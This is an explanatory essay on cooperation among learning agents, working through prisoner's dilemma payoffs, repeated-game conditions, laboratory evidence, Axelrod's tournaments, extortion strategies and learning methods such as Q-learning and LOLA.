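# Repeated Interaction, Reputation and Trust Among Learning Agents

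## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the basic terms

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting (taking the action that serves only itself), but all are worse off if all defect. Neighbours face one when each can either dump rubbish in a shared lake or haul it to a landfill, and so do two traders who must each send their goods before seeing whether the other has. Game theorists have studied such situations since the early 1950s, mostly through small games in which numbers represent what each player gets. Computer scientists also study these games because software agents increasingly deal with each other, and an agent built to maximise its own reward has the same reason to defect as a selfish person.

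Software that trades on people's behalf already exists. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company's San Francisco office, 69 employees each got an agent that haggled over their belongings for a week without asking for their approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and swapped the goods in person, so no agent could take a payment and send nothing.

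### One trade and its payoffs

Suppose agents A and B each own an hour of computing time every day, worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other agent, which is busier at that time. They agree to swap. Each then either delivers its hour or cheats by keeping it, without seeing what the other does. If both deliver, each ends up with 2. If both cheat, each ends up with 1. If only one delivers, it ends up with nothing and the other has both hours, worth 3 in total.

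| A's payoff, then B's | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delivers, A gets 2 for delivering and 3 for cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 for delivering and 1 for cheating. Cheating gets A 1 more in both cases, so A can choose without predicting what B will do. Game theorists say that cheating strictly dominates delivering. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had delivered.

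Mutual cheating is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both agents deliver, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by cheating. If only one delivers, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by cheating too. If both cheat, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players.

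This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash commented that this did not settle whether defection was rational in a single round, since a hundred rounds make a different game. The same entry also presents the dilemma as a trade between two people who each prefer the other's cap, and argues that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

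Researchers write the four payoffs as T (temptation, here 3), R (reward, 2), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Like most work on repeated play, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet this condition, since 4 > 3. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these same payoffs to agents built on large language models, and every model they tested defected when it played only once.

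The same numbers come out of a simpler game. In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls it the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player gets:

- b − c = 1 if both cooperate,
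- −c = −1 if it alone cooperates,
- b = 2 if it alone defects,
- 0 if both defect.

Add 1 to each and the trading payoffs return: 2, 0, 3, 1. The added 1 is the hour that each agent owned before the swap. *Coopshift* (2026) uses the same device in a three-player version, where everyone starts with 2 points. Because a player gets the extra point whatever it does, the point never changes which action is better. (It would matter if an agent's conduct affected how many rounds it gets to play, since every round then brings a bonus.)

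A prisoner's dilemma splits up this way only if the temptation to defect is equally strong against a cooperator and against a defector, T − R = P − S, a property that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls equal gains from switching. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also make a prisoner's dilemma, but there defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. When the split works, two numbers describe the whole conflict, because cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the pair's joint payoff by b − c. In the table, the joint payoff is 2 when nobody delivers, 3 when one agent does and 4 when both do.

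### Agents that learn

An agent's policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. A script that always delivers has a fixed policy, while a learning agent changes how it acts based on what has happened to it. Three ways of doing so are common.

Q-learning works by estimating the value of each action. The agent stores a number for each action and, after trying one, moves its number part of the way towards what it received:

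new estimate = old estimate + α × (what it received − old estimate)

where α is a small step size. If A values cheating at 1.0, cheats a cooperator, receives 3 and uses a step of 0.1, the estimate rises to 1.2. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number and now and then tries another. In the full method it keeps separate numbers for each situation, and "what it received" includes a discounted estimate of what the next situation is worth. That addition matters a great deal here. An agent that can see the previous round can thereby learn that cheating today leads into a poorer tomorrow.

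Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the probabilities of acting. The agent acts, compares the reward with what it usually gets, and makes actions that did better than usual more likely. Let A deliver with probability p and B with probability q. Averaging over the four cells of the table, A's expected payoff in a single round is

1 − p + 2q.

A's expected payoff falls by 1 per unit of p, its own probability of cooperating, and rises by 2 per unit of q, B's probability. These amounts are c and b again. A controls only p, so its learning lowers p, and B's learning lowers q for the same reason. If both probabilities start at 0.9, each agent has an expected payoff of 1.9. If both agents then cut their probabilities by 0.1, each gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.2 from the other's, so its expected payoff falls to 1.8. The decline continues until both have an expected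 payoff of 1, even though each agent's own change raises its payoff at every step.

An agent of this kind is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own reward while treating its partners as a fixed part of the environment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that agents optimising independently often end up in mutual defection.

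In-context learning changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. A sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, predicts what comes next from everything in its input. If the input holds the record of past rounds, the model's behaviour can shift as that record grows. Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models against partners that each followed five fixed probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Within a game of 100 rounds, the model adapted to its partner and settled on the best reply, without being told which partner it faced. The same agent can thus learn quickly from its input and slowly through its weights, but it loses the quick adaptation once the record drops out of the input.

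All this gets harder when the partner learns too. Methods designed for a single learner assume that the same action in the same situation keeps yielding the same average payoff. Suppose A has learned that delivering is worth 2 because B has been delivering, and B then learns to cheat. Delivering now yields 0, but with a step size of 0.1, A needs seven rounds of zeros before its estimate falls below the 1 it could have had by cheating. In a single round, B's change would not affect A's best action, since cheating is better whatever B does. Over many rounds it does, because delivering is worthwhile with a partner that reciprocates but wasted on one that always cheats.

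Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, stresses that the shifts come from the structured learning of the other agents, not from random noise. They are therefore partly predictable, and an agent could even choose its actions to influence what its partner learns, a practice called opponent shaping. The process is not guaranteed to settle, though, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents can adapt to each other in an endless cycle. For example, A could learn to cheat a lenient B, B could learn to retaliate, A could learn to deliver again, and B, no longer being cheated, could drift back to leniency. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, states that independent learners may fail to converge except in special settings, although they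 often do well enough in practice.

### Repetition, reputation and trust

Repeated interaction, reputation and trust are different kinds of things, and each can occur without the others. People often confuse them, perhaps because a long and happy business relationship has all three.

In repeated interaction, the same two agents meet more than once, and each round is followed by another with some probability δ, called the continuation probability. Repetition makes direct reciprocity possible, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. If δ is large enough relative to what an agent gives up by cooperating, reciprocity can make cheating leave the agent worse off. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, however, and two agents can meet every day for a year and cheat each other every time. Agents also have to notice that they are in a relationship, which current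 software does not reliably do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

Reputation is the information about an agent's behavior in a dealing that is available to agents who took no part in it. It supports indirect reciprocity, which means treating an agent according to how it has treated others. A seller with no repeat buyers can have a reputation if its buyers leave reviews, while two agents that have traded privately for years may have none. Tewolde and colleagues separate repetition from reputation in their experiments. Under "repetition", an agent keeps the same partner and remembers what happened. Under "reputation", it gets a new partner each round, together with a record of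 that partner's earlier games. Because reputation is information, it can be missing, out of date or false without any change in the conduct it describes.

Trust is a state of the agent that has to decide. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined it as the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action. In a slightly stronger usage, which fits experiments better, trust is the willingness to act on that estimate by taking an action that benefits the agent only if the partner cooperates. Two agents that both think a partner is 60% likely to cooperate have the same level of trust under Gambetta's definition, but differ under the second if only one of them goes ahead.

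One of the games in Tewolde and colleagues' study shows how high the estimate must be. An investor gets 10 if it invests and the partner shares the returns, and 0 if it invests and the partner keeps them. If it holds back, it gets 6 if the partner would have shared and 4 if not. If the partner shares with probability q, investing yields 10q on average and holding back yields 4 + 2q, so investing is better when q is above one half. But the partner earns 20 by keeping the returns and only 10 by sharing them. A rational investor that knows this has no grounds for an estimate above one half unless something outside the single game supplies them, as repetition or reputation might.

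In the two-way trade, confidence in B gives A even less reason to cooperate. If A is certain that B will deliver, A still gets 3 for cheating and 2 for delivering. A high estimate of a partner's honesty is therefore just as useful to a cheat, and it leads to cooperation only where cheating has later consequences.

### Coordination and the stag hunt

Some failures to work together involve no temptation. In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

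| First hunter's payoff, then second's | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. A hunter that is sure its companion will hunt stag has no reason to switch to hare, since 4 is more than 3. A hunter in doubt may still choose hare, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the companion is more than 75% likely to do the same. A hunter that has no idea what its companion will do, and therefore assumes even odds, expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. This is a coordination problem, in which the agents' interests agree and they have to match their choices. Cooperation, in the sense of the trading example, is the harder problem, in which each agent gains by cheating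 a partner that does its part.

The two problems respond to different remedies. A hunter's promise to go for the stag is worth believing, because a hunter that plans to catch hare gets 3 whatever its companion does, so it gains nothing by misleading it. But a trader might promise to deliver even if it plans to cheat, because cheating earns 3 if its partner believes the promise and 1 if it doesn't.

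Some critics, including the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, hold that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of it, so the "problem" it poses has no solution. That seems right for a single round but much less so for a long relationship. Suppose the two traders each choose once between always cheating and delivering until the other cheats, and the relationship happens to last 100 rounds. Two conditional traders earn 200 each, and two cheats earn 100 each. When a conditional trader meets a cheat, the conditional trader earns 99 and the cheat earns 102. Each does best by matching the other, so the choice between these two policies is a stag hunt, and even a small chance that the partner is conditional makes the conditional policy the better choice.

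## Why meeting again makes cooperation pay

An agent that cheats a partner it will meet again may lose more later than it gains now. Suppose A and B trade hours of computing time every day, and after each trade there is another with continuation probability δ. Suppose B follows grim trigger, the harshest form of reciprocity. B delivers until A cheats once, and then cheats in every remaining round.

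If A always delivers, it gets R in each round. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so A's expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A cheats in the first round, it gets T. B never delivers again, so A should keep cheating too, and gets P in every later round. Its expected total is then

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Delivering is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). If we multiply both sides by 1 − δ and solve for δ, we get

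δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the trading payoffs, this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Counting rounds gives the same answer. If A cheats, it gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 1/2. A gains nothing by waiting to cheat, because the comparison is the same in every round until someone has cheated.

In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c and P = 0, so the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is again one half. If the benefit were ten times the cost, a 10% chance of another round would be enough.

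Many reinforcement learners also discount future rewards, which has the same effect as a lower chance of meeting again. If another round follows with probability 0.9 but the agent values a reward in that round at half as much as one now, its effective δ is 0.45, and grim trigger cannot keep it cooperating.

The threat also has to be credible, since B gives up the gains from trade by carrying it out. It is, because once A has cheated, each agent expects the other to cheat forever, and an agent that delivered alone would lose 1 per round. Game theorists call this equilibrium subgame-perfect because neither agent would want to depart from it after any history of play, including histories that never occur when both follow it.

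### When both know the last round

Suppose instead that A and B know they will trade exactly 100 times. In round 100 there are no later trades to lose, so both cheat. In round 99 both know they will cheat in round 100 whatever happens, so delivering gains them nothing later, and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1.

A random ending blocks this argument because no round is certain to be the last. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.6, where a relationship lasts 2.5 rounds on average, but not over a hundred rounds with a known end. However, the argument depends on each player being confident that the other will reason all the way back from the end. An agent that doubts this may benefit from delivering for a while.

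### What the folk theorem permits

Grim trigger can support much more than steady cooperation. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. A pair is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it. In the trade, an agent that always cheats gets at least 1 per round, so any feasible pair that gives both agents more than 1 qualifies. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

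Some of these divisions are quite unfair. Suppose that both deliver for two rounds, A cheats in the third while B delivers, and the cycle then repeats. A averages 7/3 per round and B averages 4/3. If both would respond to any departure from this pattern by cheating forever, B does best to keep to it when δ is 0.9, since B would get only 1 per round after a departure.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is. If B always cheats, each delivery lowers A's payoff by 1 and doesn't change what B does later. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) quotes the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who called repeated-game theory "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions.

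### How sure an agent must be of its partner

The condition on δ assumes that A knows B is following grim trigger. In practice A has to guess. If B might instead always cheat, A risks getting 0 in the first round. With δ = 0.8, A's expected totals are:

| A's policy | B follows grim trigger | B always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 10 | 4 |
| **Always cheat** | 7 | 5 |

When the two traders each choose a policy once, they are playing a stag hunt. If A thinks B follows grim trigger with probability p, grim trigger is worth 4 + 6p to A and always cheating is worth 5 + 2p, so grim trigger is better if p is above 1/4.

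For other values of δ, the required probability is (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9 it is 1/9. At δ = 0.5 it is 1, because A gets 4 from either policy even when its partner is certain to follow grim trigger, and any doubt makes cheating the better policy. A δ that barely meets the condition for equilibrium is therefore of little use to an agent that is unsure of its partner.

The belief threshold also depends on S, the payoff for delivering to a cheat, which does not appear in the condition on δ. If S were −4 instead of 0, grim trigger could still sustain cooperation for any δ of 0.5 or more. But at δ = 0.8, A would need to be at least 62.5% confident in B, up from 25%.

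Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to follow either policy. With the trading payoffs, this requires δ ≥ 2/3.

### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested these conditions on 266 undergraduates at New York University. After each round, a computer randomly determined whether the game continued, with probability δ set at 1/2 or 3/4. When a game ended, the students started another with new partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 games for money. Defecting against a cooperator paid 50 points, mutual defection paid 25, and cooperating with a defector paid 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

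The table lists the six combinations by how confident a student had to be for grim trigger to beat always defecting. The last two columns give the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| δ | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Confidence needed | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
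| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, cooperation had little to do with the required confidence, but over all games it rose almost steadily as the required confidence fell. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it dropped from 29% early in the sessions to under 6% later. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it declined from 31% to 22%. It grew only where it was risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%, though it ended lower than it began in three of those nine sessions.

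Students also seem to have updated their beliefs as they played. In all six treatments, they were more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their previous partner had opened by cooperating. A few early encounters can therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to come to cooperate at different rates, which helps explain the differences between sessions.

The pattern holds beyond one university. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018), a survey, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the fifteenth game, 63% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 20% where it was not. Risk dominance still left much unexplained, and cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for someone with little confidence in their partner.

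Early studies made repetition look unimportant because their participants had little experience with the game. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one repeated game at each continuation probability, δ. Raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Using later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with the same payoffs, the same change in δ would have increased it from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth game.

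People also respond to a known last round, but less completely than the theory predicts. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games with a random ending to fixed-length games that lasted equally long on average, and found significantly more cooperation with the random ending. In the fixed-length games that the survey covers, people often cooperate at first and stop near the end. However, one study of contributions to a public good found that contributions were no higher with a random ending, although they fell more between the first round and the last when the number of rounds was fixed.

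### Strategies with a memory of one round

Grim trigger is one of many ways to make a partner's future depend on its conduct. A memory-one strategy is a policy that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. There are four possible outcomes of that round, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the strategy, plus one for the opening move. Researchers write the four as a vector,

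(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD),

where C stands for cooperating, D for defecting, and the agent's own action comes first. For example, p_CD is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected.

| Strategy | Opening move | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Grim trigger | C | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | (1, q, 1, q) |
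| Win-stay lose-shift | C | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action. In the donation game, it makes steady cooperation worthwhile under the same condition as grim trigger, δ ≥ c/b. A partner that defects once saves c and loses b in the next round, if there is one.

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. If q is too high, the partner gains by cheating. With the trading payoffs, cheating once gains the partner 1 and lowers the chance of receiving an hour worth 2 in the next round from 1 to q. The expected loss deters cheating only if 2δ(1 − q) ≥ 1. At δ = 0.8, a generous agent can overlook at most 37.5% of defections and still deter cheating.

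Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if it got one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and switches if it got P or S. Two agents that follow it punish a defection with one round of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. In the trade, this punishment is slightly too mild, because a cheater gains 1 now and loses 1 only if there is a next round. Cheating is therefore worthwhile at any δ below 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, the same punishment would deter cheating if δ were at least 0.5.

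These differences matter more when agents make mistakes, because grim trigger never recovers from one. Without mistakes, two agents following any of the four strategies that open with C cooperate forever, so an observer cannot tell which strategies they are using.

Researchers therefore have to infer people's strategies from the games in which somebody defects. In the studies surveyed by Dal Bó and Fréchette, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the estimated strategies in 15 of 17 treatments. Win-stay lose-shift never makes up a sizeable share. One small experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues used payoffs equivalent to those of the trade, with δ = 3/4. The estimated shares were 40% tit-for-tat, 30% always defect, 21% grim trigger and 9% a suspicious tit-for-tat that opens with defection. At that δ, cooperating is worthwhile if an agent is at least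 one-third confident that its partner reciprocates, so it was a sensible choice in this group.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. For the first, 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma submitted programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the most points over all its matches won. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned each program 600 points per match, and steady mutual defection 200.

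Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points, ahead of the runner-up's 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defect first. The eighth averaged 472 points and the ninth only 401.

For the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants what had happened in the first and kept the length of the matches secret. The field grew to 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod said it succeeded because it was nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand. Many readers took this as general advice for dealing with other people.

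Tit-for-tat cannot outscore the partner it is playing, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It won by doing fairly well with almost everyone, so its success depended on which programs entered. In the first tournament, the results depended heavily on two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of them, Downing, tit-for-tat earned 597 points, while six of the other seven nice programs earned between 158 and 309.

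Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, tested how much the tournament format affected the results. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They split the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30%. Nice programs, which don't defect first, won 99.7% as a group. The change of format therefore weakened the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for not defecting first.

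Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the second tournament running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It mostly plays tit-for-tat but checks every 25 rounds whether its partner seems random or hostile. The programs cooperated in 75% of moves, perhaps because many entrants had written theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

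When Knight and colleagues added a few newer strategies, tit-for-tat remained hard to beat, since the original entrants still dominated the field. When they added all 209 they had, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by computer, which seemed to gain by exploiting weaker entrants while cooperating with each other. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) reports that tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of an earlier tournament with 176 strategies.

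No strategy is best against every partner, so these rankings should not be read as identifying a single best one. Always defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects, but cooperating is the best reply to grim trigger when δ is high. A strategy cannot open with both moves, so it cannot be the best reply to both partners.

### Extortion

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a memory-one strategy can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the partner does. Most researchers had thought this impossible. Press and Dyson called such strategies zero-determinant, after the algebra in their proof. That algebra isn't needed with the trading payoffs.

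Suppose A delivers with probability 0.8 if B delivered in the previous round, and never delivers if B cheated. Its vector is (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), which is tit-for-tat except that A cheats a fifth of the time when it should return a favour. If B delivers in a share y of all rounds, A delivers in a share 0.8y. An agent's average payoff is 1, minus its own rate of delivery, plus twice its partner's rate, so over a long relationship:

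- A averages 1 − 0.8y + 2y = 1 + 1.2y,
- B averages 1 − y + 1.6y = 1 + 0.6y.

A's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice B's. In general, an extortion strategy enforces

s_A − P = χ(s_B − P),

where s_A and s_B are the average scores and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Here χ = 2. Tit-for-tat has χ = 1, which is why it ends up level with its partner in the long run.

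B can change y but not the ratio, and its own average rises with y. Its best reply is therefore to deliver every time, which gives B an average of 1.6 and A 2.2. B would get 2 from mutual cooperation, but it cannot reach that score by retaliating, because each delivery it withholds lowers its own score too. A cannot be too greedy, though, because if it returned fewer than half of B's deliveries, B would do better to cheat.

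This works only if B adapts to A and A does not adapt to B. If B understands the arrangement, it could refuse to deliver until A offers better terms. Compared with full cooperation, refusing lowers B's payoff by 0.6 per round and A's by 1.2, so A has more to lose from a standoff. If both agents follow A's strategy, each returns only 80% of the other's deliveries, so cooperation dwindles to nothing and both end up with 1 per round.

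Extortion has not done especially well against a varied field of strategies either. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant and other strategies to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, the zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking. The winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy, which accepts the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. It cooperated in 93% of its moves.

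## How agents learn to cooperate with the same partner

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies make cooperation an equilibrium, but a learning agent has to find such a strategy by trial and error while its partner is learning too. The simplest learners usually fail and end up defecting against each other.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

Suppose A and B trade hours of computing time every day for a very long time. A delivers with probability x if B delivered in the previous round, and with probability y if B cheated. To keep the example small, let B deliver with probability q whatever A has done. A then delivers in a share a = y + q(x − y) of all rounds. Per round,

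- A averages 1 − a + 2q,
- B averages 1 − q + 2a.

Both are naive policy-gradient learners, so each treats the other's probabilities as fixed and moves its own in the direction that raises its own average. A's average changes by −q per unit of x and by −(1 − q) per unit of y. Both are negative, so A learns to deliver less often, whatever B did. B's average changes by 2(x − y) − 1 per unit of q, so B learns to deliver more only if A already reciprocates fairly strongly, with x exceeding y by more than one half.

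A random starting policy seldom has a large enough gap between x and y. If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance is one in eight. If x, y and q all start at one half, B begins to deliver less at once, because A treats it the same whether or not it delivers. The gap then widens, since y falls faster than x once B mostly cheats. But if all three probabilities have the same learning rate, the gap peaks at about 0.36, which is too small, and B stops delivering altogether. After that, neither agent gains by delivering.

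A would do better in the long run if it reciprocated, because B would then learn to deliver. But A's gradient treats q as fixed, so it includes the immediate reward A loses by reciprocating but omits the effect on B's learning.

In the full game, B's actions can depend on A's as well, and two patient agents that both start close to tit-for-tat can stay there, but few random starts are that close. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 pairs of naive learners with memory-one policies and exact gradients. Their payoffs are the trading payoffs minus 3. On the trading scale, the naive learners averaged 1.02 per round, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

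### Q-learners that reach cooperation

Q-learners also treat their partner as part of the environment, yet some of them do learn to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two such agents can start out always defecting and arrive at win-stay lose-shift. (The word "collude" comes from economics, where the same outcome between sellers would harm their customers.)

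The proof requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P), the level at which win-stay lose-shift deters cheating. That rules out the trading payoffs, but a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, needs only a discount factor above one half. Take a discount factor of 0.6 and let the agents start with these estimates:

| What happened in the previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
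|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 4 |

Defecting has the higher estimate in both rows, so the agents begin by defecting. Learning then goes through three phases.

1. Both get 0 in every round, so the estimate of 2 sinks towards 0. When it drops below 1, both agents cooperate.
2. They have now both cooperated, and in that situation the estimate for defecting is still 4, so they defect in the next round. They go on alternating between the two actions. Defecting as part of this pattern is worth only about 1.9, so the estimate of 4 sinks too. When it drops below 3, both agents keep cooperating.
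3. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. The estimate for cooperating climbs from 3 towards 5, and the agents have no reason to change again.

Whether the agents learn to cooperate depends heavily on their initial estimates. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start higher than the actual value of mutual defection, or the agents never try cooperating. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start higher than the value of the alternating pattern, or they never leave that pattern.

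An even stronger assumption is that both agents use the same table of estimates, so they always switch in the same round. If each had its own table and one switched first, that agent would get −1 and learn that cooperating is a mistake. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which agents with separate tables still play win-stay lose-shift most of the time, but keep moving between strategies.

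Exploration also has to be rare. In the simulations, cooperation disappeared when the agents took the lower-valued action 20% of the time. For agents that explore, the proof guarantees only that with high probability they reach either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating pattern. In experiments, the result also held for Q-learners that used a small neural network instead of a table, provided the network first trained against a partner that moved at random. So naive learners can reach cooperation, but here they do so through optimistic estimates and synchronised switching, without accounting for what their partner is learning.

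### Learning with the partner's learning in view

Foerster and colleagues changed the update itself. In their method, known as LOLA, A chooses its policy for how well it will do after B has taken its next learning step. Write V_A and V_B for the two agents' expected returns, and θ_A and θ_B for the numbers that define their policies. A assumes that B is a naive learner and will change θ_B by

η ∇_B V_B,

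where η is the size of B's step and ∇_B means the gradient with respect to θ_B. A then changes θ_A in the direction

∇_A V_A + η (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A ∇_B V_B.

The first term is the naive gradient. The added term multiplies how much A gains from a change in B's policy by how much A can change the direction of B's learning. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that A treats B's learning step as a function of A's own policy. An agent that only predicted B's next policy and chose the best reply would have no reason to reciprocate.

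In the trading example, A's average rises by 2 − (x − y) per unit of q. B's gradient was 2(x − y) − 1, so raising x by one unit raises that gradient by 2, and raising y lowers it by 2. The LOLA directions are therefore

- for x: −q + 2η[2 − (x − y)],
- for y: −(1 − q) − 2η[2 − (x − y)].

If x, y and q all start at one half, A's gradients in x and y are −0.5 + 4η and −0.5 − 4η. When η is above 1/8, A raises x and lowers y, so it returns more of B's deliveries, forgives fewer of its defections and moves towards tit-for-tat. B starts to deliver more once x exceeds y by more than one half. In a single round, however, B's gradient is −1 whatever A does, so the added term is zero and a LOLA agent defects like any other.

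In Foerster and colleagues' 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents earned an average of 1.94 per round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. The 81% may be too high, since the same measure gives 21% for naive learners, which earned barely more than they would have from mutual defection. When the LOLA agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, their average earnings fell to 1.83 per round.

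The choice of learning rule can itself be treated as a game. Converted to the trading payoffs, the results were:

| Average payoff of the agent in the row | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

LOLA does better in both columns, so a self-interested agent would adopt it whichever rule its partner used. An agent that looked one level further, by assuming its partner was using LOLA, got 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 that plain LOLA got.

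### LOLA's faults and the later methods

LOLA requires A to know B's policy, payoffs and learning rule, and it considers only B's next learning step. When both agents use LOLA, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes such agents as arrogant, because each expects to influence its partner without being influenced in turn.

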